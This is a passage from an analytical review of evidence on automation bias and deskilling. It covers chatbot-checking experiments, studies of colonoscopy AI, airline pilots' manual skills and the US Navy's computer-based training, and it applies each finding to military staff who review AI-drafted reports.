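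The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested motivation. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in a group without pay or feedback. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, so neither group should have known more. Willingness to think made a large difference, although the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the money and how much from the feedback.

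Motivation did not remove the problem either. People who received pay and feedback solved 64 percent of puzzles when the chatbot was unavailable, but only 46 percent when it was available and wrong. Many accepted wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved themselves.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut the share of puzzles they solved without the chatbot from 47 to 33 percent. But when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72 percent of the time, about as often as participants with no limit (75 percent). Unlimited time evidently does little to help people who aren't inclined to check. A captain who got the summary at 06:00 instead of 06:50 might initial it earlier without checking it more carefully.

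Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these findings as important for anyone who manages people, and they probably are. But the participants were not reviewing work in their own field, and Shaw and Nave did not compare experts with novices. Their closest measure of expertise was a two-minute intelligence test. In the first experiment, people who scored higher followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second, the scores did not predict who followed its advice.

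### Four weeks of checking news with AI

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) examined whether people who regularly check claims with AI get better at spotting false ones, as they should if checking is a form of practice. They found no such improvement.

Rani and colleagues asked 67 participants to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, in three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items without it. The researchers had removed every item that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants had good reason to trust it.

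The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On new items judged straight afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. On items judged at the start of a session, before people used the chatbot, it was 6.8 points lower, but that fall could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of nearly 2.

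A lasting loss of skill should also have shown up clearly at the start of the next session. The pattern looks more like a temporary effect that wore off between sessions, and Rani and colleagues mention short-term dependence on the chatbot and mental fatigue as possible causes. Their study therefore provides stronger evidence that people failed to learn than that they got worse.

The 15-point fall is very hard to interpret without a group that worked unaided. If such a group had attended the same sessions, checked the same items and also fallen by 15 points, the cause would be boredom, tiredness or harder items, not the chatbot. If the group had stayed level, the chatbot would have lowered scores by 15 points, and if the group had improved by 5 points through practice, by 20. The published results are equally compatible with all three. Rani and colleagues acknowledge the missing group as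 a limitation. Trattner would also delay the final test so that temporary effects could wear off.

The fall in accuracy came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on these dropped by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had just become more willing to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen, but it did not. This pattern deserves a follow-up with a proper comparison group, partly because spotting false items is the part of the task most like a reviewer's job.

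### Comparing the effects of knowledge, willingness and time

The experiments differ in which of a reviewer's three needs they varied.

| Experiment | Knowledge | Willingness to look | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Varied, through experience | Probably varied with experience | Not varied |
| AI-literacy trial | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Varied for AI, hardly for the task | Probably varied with confidence | Slightly varied (7 or 10 seconds) |
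| Kahn and colleagues | Varied between cadets and civilians | Probably varied too | Same limits for both groups |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | Not varied | Varied, together with feedback | Not varied |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | Not varied | Not varied | Varied |
| Rani and colleagues | No comparison group | No comparison group | No comparison group |

Only Shaw and Nave randomly varied one of the three needs, willingness, between groups, so the evidence that willingness matters is stronger than the evidence that knowledge matters. Researchers can't randomly assign years of experience to radiologists, but they could teach a random half of a group about enemy road moves and then give everyone the garrison sentence. The lower debugging scores of Shen and Tamkin's AI group hint that the untaught half might do worse.

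The effects of experience and motivation were also surprisingly similar in size. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions 46 percent of the time, and inexperienced ones 20 percent. Pay and feedback raised the rejection of wrong puzzle answers from 20 to 42 percent. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but an army worried about errors like the sixteen vehicles might gain as much from making captains open the reports as from giving them years of extra drafting practice. Motivation would help less with the garrison sentence, because a captain who knows nothing about road moves has no reason to check that sentence in particular.

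Dratsch's figures also give a rough idea of how much expertise helps. Suppose a model fabricates something in 5 percent of 1,000 drafts, and reviewers miss fabrications as often as the radiologists gave a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion. Very experienced reviewers would miss 27 of the 50 fabrications, and inexperienced ones would miss 40. The invented miss rates of 20 and 70 percent used earlier gave 10 and 35, which made expertise look considerably more helpful than it was in this experiment.

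Thirteen fewer false statements reaching a commander is still a real benefit. But a model that fabricated in 3.4 percent of drafts instead of 5 percent would achieve the same reduction with inexperienced reviewers, as long as the remaining fabrications were no harder to notice.

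## Records of doctors' unaided performance after using AI

A radiologist who follows a wrong AI suggestion in an experiment has not necessarily lost any skill. To test whether regular AI use reduces skill, researchers need to study doctors who have used it at work for months and then work without it. Colonoscopy records make this possible because hospitals count what doctors find, and some hospitals use AI for only part of the work. One study of these records is the best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling, but two larger studies found no decline.

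### How AI helps doctors find polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects its wall, mostly while withdrawing the camera. The aim is to find and remove polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

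Hospitals judge endoscopists mainly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, report that each extra percentage point in this rate is associated with about a 3 percent lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations. Studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row suggest that doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas.

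AI usually helps doctors while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without it.

### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After its introduction, the AI switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

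The share of unaided procedures in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. They found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with the roughly 184 expected at the old rate. The data are compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so something other than AI may have changed. The later patients were a little younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and more of them were men. Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so these differences have opposite effects. Adjusting for both barely changed the result, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients. Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remain.

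The doctors also became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the doctors might have found less because they were tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

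During the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than the 28.4 percent they had found unaided before the AI arrived. An effective AI should have raised the rate if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same. This suggests that something affected all the later procedures, with or without AI. It could have been the patients or the workload, but doctors who had learned to look less carefully might also find fewer adenomas even with AI.

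In these figures, AI seems to add three points compared with unaided procedures from the same months, but to subtract three compared with the months before. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the control groups had already been using it. Zhou objects that nobody can know this without checking how each trial worked. An army could have the same problem if it compared AI summaries with those of lieutenants who normally use AI. The AI would look better than it would next to lieutenants who had always written their own.

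Most of the fall came from the two centres that had the highest rates to begin with.

| Centre | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a centre that had an unusually good autumn falls back to its normal level. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest. It explains the drop in the overall rate less well, because centres that had an unusually bad autumn should have risen.

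Another criticism, made by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, is that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's other measures. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. But the number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the main detection rate fell by about the same proportion. The drop in adenomas per colonoscopy narrowly missed statistical significance because that number varies more between patients. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half. These measures are therefore weak evidence for or against a loss of skill.

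### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors' habits might have changed. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on.

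van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, prefer the term "skill reallocation". In their view, a doctor who can count on the AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as getting every fold of the bowel into view. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. It is a reasonable idea, but the Polish data contain no sign that anything else improved.

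An S-2 with ten years' experience will not forget in three months how far heavy trucks can drive in a night. But if the network goes down one morning, the S-2 might read the overnight reports less closely than they would have before AI drafting. A commander could probably correct that lapse faster than a loss of knowledge.

In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Sánchez likewise classes the result as a "signal", the review's label for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

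### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a study they planned in advance. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced and had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000, which the researchers defined as inexperienced. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

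| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last, but the doctors' rate after they lost the AI did not differ significantly from their rate at the start. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no change, with a plausible range of 0.79 to 1.34. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in any phase.

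Most of the rise in the inexperienced doctors' detection rate, from 31.9 percent at the start to 36.3 percent in the last phase, comes from a change in who performed the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 in the last phase. Two others, who had above-average rates from the start, performed 112 and 132. If every doctor had kept the same detection rate throughout, this change would still have raised the group's rate to 35.8 percent.

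In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors also saw older patients and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, a group in which doctors found polyps much less often. Both changes should have raised the detection rate. The published odds ratio appears to adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients, so a small loss of skill could have gone undetected.

The small number of late procedures also makes the result imprecise. The plausible range for the final rate is about 27 to 39 percent for the inexperienced doctors and about 23 to 31 percent for the experienced ones. The trial therefore can't rule out a fall of five points among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. For experienced doctors, at least, the two results conflict less than they appear to, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, describes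 the research on deskilling as inconsistent.

### Whether the effect wears off

Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and Pedersen and colleagues propose a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors did their unaided procedures while they were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs once they no longer had the AI. If doctors depend on AI only while they use it regularly, their detection would fall in the first situation and recover in the second.

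This is plausible, but other differences between the studies could also explain the results. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor is probably most likely to miss. The experienced Norwegians may also have paid little attention to the AI, which would have made them unlikely to become dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it. Some of the doctors disliked its sound alerts, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less keen on the software.

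If the effect is temporary, officers in a brigade that lost its AI for a month should recover. A captain who reviews AI drafts every day would benefit less, because that captain never gets a break from them.

A Japanese study makes the reconciliation harder to accept. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one hospital from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline in unaided detection. Half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI throughout, so unaided procedures took place alongside AI-assisted ones, as in Poland. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

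Okumura and colleagues classed doctors who had detection rates of 25 percent or more before the AI arrived as strong detectors, and the rest as weak detectors. They then kept a running tally of how unaided procedures compared with an acceptable standard. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same study, describes checking this tally in blocks of 50 colonoscopies. The strong detectors' results improved, while the weak detectors' showed no significant change.

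*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomes this as reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and strong detectors might have improved over three years anyway. A running tally also keeps improving for doctors who stay above the standard, even if their skill does not change. The study is therefore better evidence that skills did not decline than that doctors learned from the AI.

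The Japanese doctors did not get worse at unaided detection, which suggests that continued exposure to AI is not enough to lower it. Detection might dip in the first few months and then recover, which a three-year trend could hide. Or AI may have had little to do with the fall among the Polish doctors. A study that followed the same doctors month by month, with a comparison group that never used AI, could distinguish these explanations.

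The difference between strong and weak detectors could matter for a military staff. The editorial compares the AI to satellite navigation, which is useful only to someone who can already drive. An S-2 who knows the enemy well might learn from a model's draft by noticing its errors, while a lieutenant who doesn't would read it without noticing them. But the strong detectors may have improved because they were more careful people to begin with.

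The detection rate may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter from February 2026, reexamines Okumura's data and finds that the hospital detected larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Misawa and colleagues had reported only a small difference for advanced adenomas (4.1 percent with AI and 4.7 percent without), which could easily be due to chance. If the letter is right, a doctor could keep a good detection rate and still get worse at finding the larger adenomas and cancers. In the same way, a captain could correct every place name and still miss the garrison sentence.

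### Doctors who are still learning

None of these three studies followed doctors who had used AI from the start. The Polish doctors were all experienced, although the editorial wrongly describes the fall in performance as worst among the less experienced. The Japanese study left out examinations by novices. The "inexperienced" Norwegians had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Their closest military equivalent is a lieutenant who has already written 100 summaries without AI.

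Still, 100 colonoscopies do not complete a doctor's training. Altal and colleagues cite a study in which trainees needed about 450 before they missed fewer than a quarter of adenomas, so some of the Norwegians were probably still learning. Their procedures in the first and last phases were, on average, about 17 months apart. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged detection rate could mean that AI had held them back.

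But the trainees might not have improved even without AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite other research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies. They acknowledge that the passage of time makes their results hard to interpret. A group of similar trainees who never used AI would have shown how much improvement to expect.

Researchers have studied beginners, but only while the AI was on. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, in which the doctors were trainees or had relatively little experience. In one trial, the trainees had done no more than 20 colonoscopies, and in another they had done none independently. Across the five trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about seven percentage points. Altal and colleagues warn that this does not establish that training with AI makes endoscopists more competent when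 they work independently.

Testing those beginners again without AI would be of limited help, because in the two trials with the least experienced trainees, the researchers randomly assigned patients, not trainees, to AI. The same few trainees therefore probably saw both groups of patients and practised both with and without AI. To test for never-skilling, researchers would have to randomly assign the trainees themselves, let one group learn with AI from the first day, and compare how both groups perform without it a year or two later.

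Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, also studied doctors in training. Eight radiology residents in Italy, four in their first year and four in their third, scored the lung damage in 150 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients on a scale from 0 to 18. They scored 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with its scores always visible. The AI was better at this than the average radiologist. When residents could choose, they requested its scores for 70 percent of the images. With AI, they made smaller errors and agreed with one another more.

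The residents' response to the AI's mistakes is more relevant to reviewers. A panel of experts had judged errors of up to two points acceptable. When the AI was wrong by slightly more than that, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was wrong by more than three points, their errors levelled off at an average of about 2.8 points. They apparently noticed that something was badly wrong, but their scores were still outside the acceptable range. A lieutenant might similarly reject a false claim that trucks drove 3,400 kilometres overnight but accept a false claim that they drove 340.

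Savardi and colleagues interpret this as resilience to deskilling, but they never tested the residents without AI after a period of using it, so the study can't show whether anyone gained or lost skill. Its results concern automation bias and fit Dratsch's finding that inexperienced radiologists often follow a wrong suggestion.

### Finding polyps and catching false statements

An endoscopist looks for something visible in a moving image, while a captain who questions the garrison sentence relies on background knowledge. If detection fell in the Polish study because the endoscopists looked less attentively, the result is little evidence about whether background knowledge fades. It is more relevant to errors like the sixteen vehicles at the ford, which a reviewer can catch through careful checking alone.

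The AI in these studies also takes over much less of the work than a language model does. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove, and so gets a lot of practice in every procedure. A lieutenant who asks a model for a summary may skip the whole task. Even if colonoscopy AI proved harmless, AI drafting might prevent people from learning.

Testing people without AI also matches a doctor's work more closely than a military reviewer's. A doctor may have to work without AI because the equipment fails or another hospital doesn't have it. A captain who reviews AI drafts always works with the AI's output, and needs to notice when it is wrong. The closest equivalent in colonoscopy would be finding the adenomas that the AI failed to mark, which the overall detection rate does not measure separately.

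Norway's national registry records whether a doctor found a polyp in each colonoscopy, so researchers can compare the same doctor's results over several years. Armed forces have no comparable count of the false statements each reviewer catches, so existing records would not show whether captains had become a fifth worse at catching them, as the Polish doctors apparently did at finding adenomas.

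## Records of skill loss among pilots and naval officers

Pilots and ship's officers are easier to test than reviewers, because researchers can put them in a simulator and count their mistakes. Airline pilots are the standard example of deskilling, because autopilots took over most of their flying decades ago. The US Navy's case looks more like never-skilling. In 2003 it began sending new officers to sea with computer discs instead of the six-month course their predecessors had taken, and in 2017 two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships. The pilots' record fits the worry about reviewers fairly well, but the Navy's fits it less well than the order of events suggests.

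### Flying a Boeing 747 without its computers

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a study of pilots who had learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying and took a test four months later. The pilots could still scan the dials and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at the mental tasks of flying, such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

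In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether automation also erodes the skills of people who fly all the time. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All 16 had learned as students to fly by hand from the basic instruments. Only two still practised this with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. None still practised navigating by radio beacon, which the flight management computer had taken over.

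In a simulator, the pilots flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. The table gives some of their results with the relevant automation off. Straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, for example, counted as an error.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Holding the assigned course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Holding the assigned speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
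| Holding the assigned altitude by hand on arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 (38%) |

The first three rows total 13 errors in 144 attempts. With the autopilot on, the same pilots made five errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Casner and colleagues describe the hand-flying as slightly rusty and report that Ebbatson and colleagues found much the same in 2010. The pilots controlled speed worst when they steered by hand but left some of the automation on. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in that condition and two of 32 with all the automation off.

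The pilots did worse at navigation, and only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a navigation error. Nearly everyone could work the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head and updating it is "flat-out intellectual work".

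A reviewer does similar work. The captain in the invented brigade catches the garrison sentence by noticing that it doesn't fit the captain's understanding of the enemy. Putting the summary into the brigade's format is more like operating the controls. If reviewers lose skills in the same order as pilots, a captain who rarely drafts could lose much of the ability to judge a summary while still being able to write a tidy one by hand.

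### Noticing a fault and following it up

Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then caused three failures. In the first two, other cockpit instruments still gave the right reading. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or neared a stall |
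|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| False airspeed everywhere | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but about a third didn't check the faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the working ones. All five who never looked at another altimeter left their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who looked. The captain would be doing the equivalent if they thought sixteen vehicles sounded like a lot but signed the summary without opening the patrol's report.

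The airspeed failure is closer to the garrison sentence, because nothing in the cockpit gave the correct figure. Fifteen pilots worked out what was wrong, and fifteen set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn that the plane is close to a stall. Half of them recovered after two warnings at most, and the others needed between four and 13. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. A pilot can evidently know that a reading is false without knowing what to do instead, and a reviewer who deletes a false sentence may likewise not know what should replace it.

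Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

### Disuse, attention and recent practice

Casner and colleagues expected that pilots could keep their navigation skills by closely following what the computer did, which is roughly what a good reviewer does with a draft. To test this, an experimenter asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, though with only 16 pilots the true figure could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

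This is encouraging for the idea that checking can serve as practice. But a pilot who daydreams in the simulator may have been inattentive that day without having lost any skill, just as the Polish endoscopists may have stopped looking so hard. Casner and colleagues also doubt that people can keep their attention on an automated system that seldom fails.

The study's larger weakness as evidence of deskilling is that it tested each pilot only once. Unlike the 1971 study, it has no earlier scores to compare with, and no group of equally experienced pilots who fly without computers. Navigating by beacon towards an unfamiliar airport may just be harder than holding a speed. A real copilot would also have pointed out problems, but the copilot in the study had orders not to. Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established template for skill loss through automation, and cite this study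 as support. Sixteen volunteers are a small sample for such a broad claim, although the agreement with the 1971 results makes chance a less likely explanation.

Other research separates recent practice from experience built up over a career. Cunha and Dearth (2019), in *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, summarise work by Hammon and Horowitz on military pilots. Marine pilots with more career flying hours dropped bombs closer to the target. Pilots of aircraft such as the F-4S, which had no automatic bombing system, were also more accurate if they had flown in the past seven days. Cunha and Dearth attribute up to 25 percent of a pilot's proficiency to recent practice and the other 75 percent to career hours. This split is rough at best because it leaves nothing for talent, and weaker pilots may also have left flying before they built up many hours.

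If staff work is at all similar, an S-2 with ten years of drafting experience can stop drafting and keep most of what they know. The lieutenant lacks most of that knowledge. Casner and colleagues add a warning that matters even more for never-skilling. Their advice on hand-flying assumes that pilots mastered it first, and cutting that early training could invalidate their findings. The study's most reassuring result therefore applies only to people who learned the skill before it was automated.

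### The Navy's course on a disc

A surface warfare officer begins as an ensign in charge of a division of perhaps 12 to 50 sailors, and has to qualify as an officer of the deck, who directs the ship's movements during a watch. Until 2003, ensigns first took a six-month classroom course in Newport, Rhode Island. The Navy then put the course on discs for ensigns to study alone aboard their first ship while working full-time. According to *Military Readiness* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the change saved about $50 million a year.

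Bowman, Crawford and Mehay (2009), in *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Computer-based Training*, studied the results at the Naval Postgraduate School. Under the new system, the time to qualify as a surface warfare officer fell from about 24 months to 16. The abolished course had accounted for six of the eight months saved.

An ensign had to score at least 80 percent on each of four disc tests before leaving the ship for a three-week course ashore. On the first day, the school tested ensigns on questions from the same discs, with the pass mark lowered to 75 percent to allow for forgetting. Across 12 classes totaling 733 officers, about 80 percent passed the navigation and seamanship part, and a similar share passed engineering. Only about 40 percent passed maritime warfare, though all were supposed to have passed that subject aboard ship.

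Some had probably forgotten the material, and others had never learned it. Bowman and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students, and 14 disliked the discs. One complained of how easy it was "just to click through to get the answers", and another admitted to cheating. The Turkish students had used GPT Base in much the same way. The researchers asked 15 ensigns about mentors, and 12 had none. Ensigns whose commanding officer held a weekly class found it very helpful.

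GAO heard similar complaints from the leaders of 11 ships in its 2010 review. Many said officers and sailors who had learned from computers needed more teaching on board than their classroom-trained predecessors. Senior enlisted sailors said they were doing work that juniors used to do unsupervised.

These are opinions from people who had taken the old course, and experienced people often think that newcomers know less. The Navy could not check these opinions because it had measured the money and time it saved but not how well the new officers did their jobs, and it had no record of how long officers took to qualify before the change. One small comparison favoured the new methods, with engineering students who took a new curriculum remembering more than those who took the traditional one. The Navy ran that test once and never repeated it aboard ship.

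The deficit in classroom knowledge also seems to have been fairly easy to repair. On the first day ashore, scores differed by type of ship, home port and college, but most of those differences had gone after three weeks of ordinary teaching. This is encouraging for an army whose captains lack book knowledge, such as how many bridging trucks a regiment owns. It is weaker evidence about judgment, which a written test barely measures.

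Unlike AI drafting, the discs replaced teaching rather than the work itself. An ensign of 2005 went to sea sooner than an ensign of 2002 and still had to stand watches on the bridge. A closer naval equivalent of a model that drafts every summary would be a computer that steered through every busy strait while the ensign watched. The disc years are evidence that self-study is a poor substitute for instructors, but they can't show what happens when practice disappears.

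### The collisions of 2017

On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan. USS John S. McCain hit another merchant ship that August. Seventeen sailors died in the two collisions. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) examined both collisions and two other accidents. According to Professional Mariner, the Navy blamed Fitzgerald's crew for failures of basic watchkeeping and navigation, among other things.

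The dates don't fit a direct link between the discs and these failures. According to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019), the Navy went back to classroom and simulator training in late 2010, long before ensigns on their first ship in 2017 had joined. The Navy takes roughly 16 years to produce a commanding officer, so an officer reaching command in 2017 would have joined in about 2001 and taken the old course. Officers trained on the discs had 7 to 14 years' service by 2017, the stage when officers run departments and train junior officers.

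So the discs may have done delayed harm by leaving the ships with weaker teachers. This delayed effect, like the one in the cohort example, is plausible but remains a guess. The Navy could have tested for it by comparing juniors who learned under disc-trained department heads with those who learned under classroom-trained ones.

The junior officers' own limited training is a better-supported cause. The restored course was much shorter than the original, lasting nine weeks with 113 hours on ship driving, 32 of them in simulators. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review*, the review found that the course had time for only half of what an officer needed to qualify, so officers had to learn the other half aboard ship.

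The ships had also become less able to teach it. Between 2001 and 2009 the Navy cut the crews of its cruisers and destroyers by about 16 percent, and leaders told GAO in 2010 that they had fewer people to train newcomers. CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, lists the discs among a series of cost-saving measures from those years that also included smaller crews, merged repair yards and smaller training teams. Anyone who blames a later decline on one of these changes has to explain why the others didn't cause it.

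Separately, the review found serious design faults in the controls for McCain's steering and throttles, which could cause even a competent sailor to fail. It also criticised a "can-do" attitude that led crews to take on risk without recognising it.

Fatigue also has to be separated from lack of skill, because a tired officer can miss a ship they know how to avoid. The Navy had raised the working week in its staffing calculations from 67 to 70 hours in 2002, as it was cutting crews. Cunha and Dearth cite research in which fatigue predicts how safely people operate vehicles. Neither fact shows how tired the two crews were, but both are reasons not to treat the collisions as a test of training alone.

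### The 2018 competency checks

A few months later, between January and March 2018, the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School tested 164 officers from 61 ships. The school chose them at random from officers who had recently qualified as officer of the deck on their first ship. Each took a written exam and then steered through traffic in a simulator, with the school's staff playing the bridge team. This was a better test of skill because everyone had a full team and the same equipment, which removed most of the other explanations for the collisions.

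Only 27 officers (16 percent) caused no concern, while 108 (66 percent) caused some concern and 29 (18 percent) caused significant concern. The school's officials told GAO that those 29 probably should not have qualified, partly because they broke basic rules of ship driving. Many officers were slow to act when a collision was imminent, according to Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018). Stars and Stripes' *Glaring deficiencies and decision paralysis* reports that many also failed to think critically in dangerous situations. Like the airline pilots, the officers had the most trouble deciding what to do once something had gone wrong.

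The Navy replied in The Washington Times (2018) that it had deliberately tested its most junior qualified officers. Ships had offered their most seasoned officers, but the admiral in charge refused them. That is a fair reason not to judge the whole fleet's safety by the result, since more experienced officers also stand watch. But it doesn't excuse the result, because all 164 officers tested were already allowed to take charge of a warship's bridge.

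Like Casner's study, the checks lack the earlier baseline needed to show a decline. The Navy had never run them before, so nobody knows how the ensigns of 2002 would have done. Perhaps first-tour officers were always this weak, and their seniors covered for them.

### Time on watch and time in the simulator

The checks are more useful for comparing officers with one another. Cunha and Dearth found that officers with more than 60 days' experience on watch as officer of the deck were 15 percentage points more likely to pass than those with less, after allowing for home port, how they had joined the Navy and other factors. This is some of the best military evidence that practice builds competence.

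The link between practice and skill is still only a correlation. A commanding officer will probably give more watches to a good ensign than to a poor one, so skill would lead to practice as well as the reverse. The measurements were also crude. The survey recorded experience in broad bands, and because different ports had different assessors, Cunha and Dearth could not tell whether a port had stronger officers or a more lenient assessor. Contrary to the overall pattern, officers who reported more experience in dense traffic did worse. Cunha and Dearth suspect that officers from quiet ports count lighter traffic as dense.

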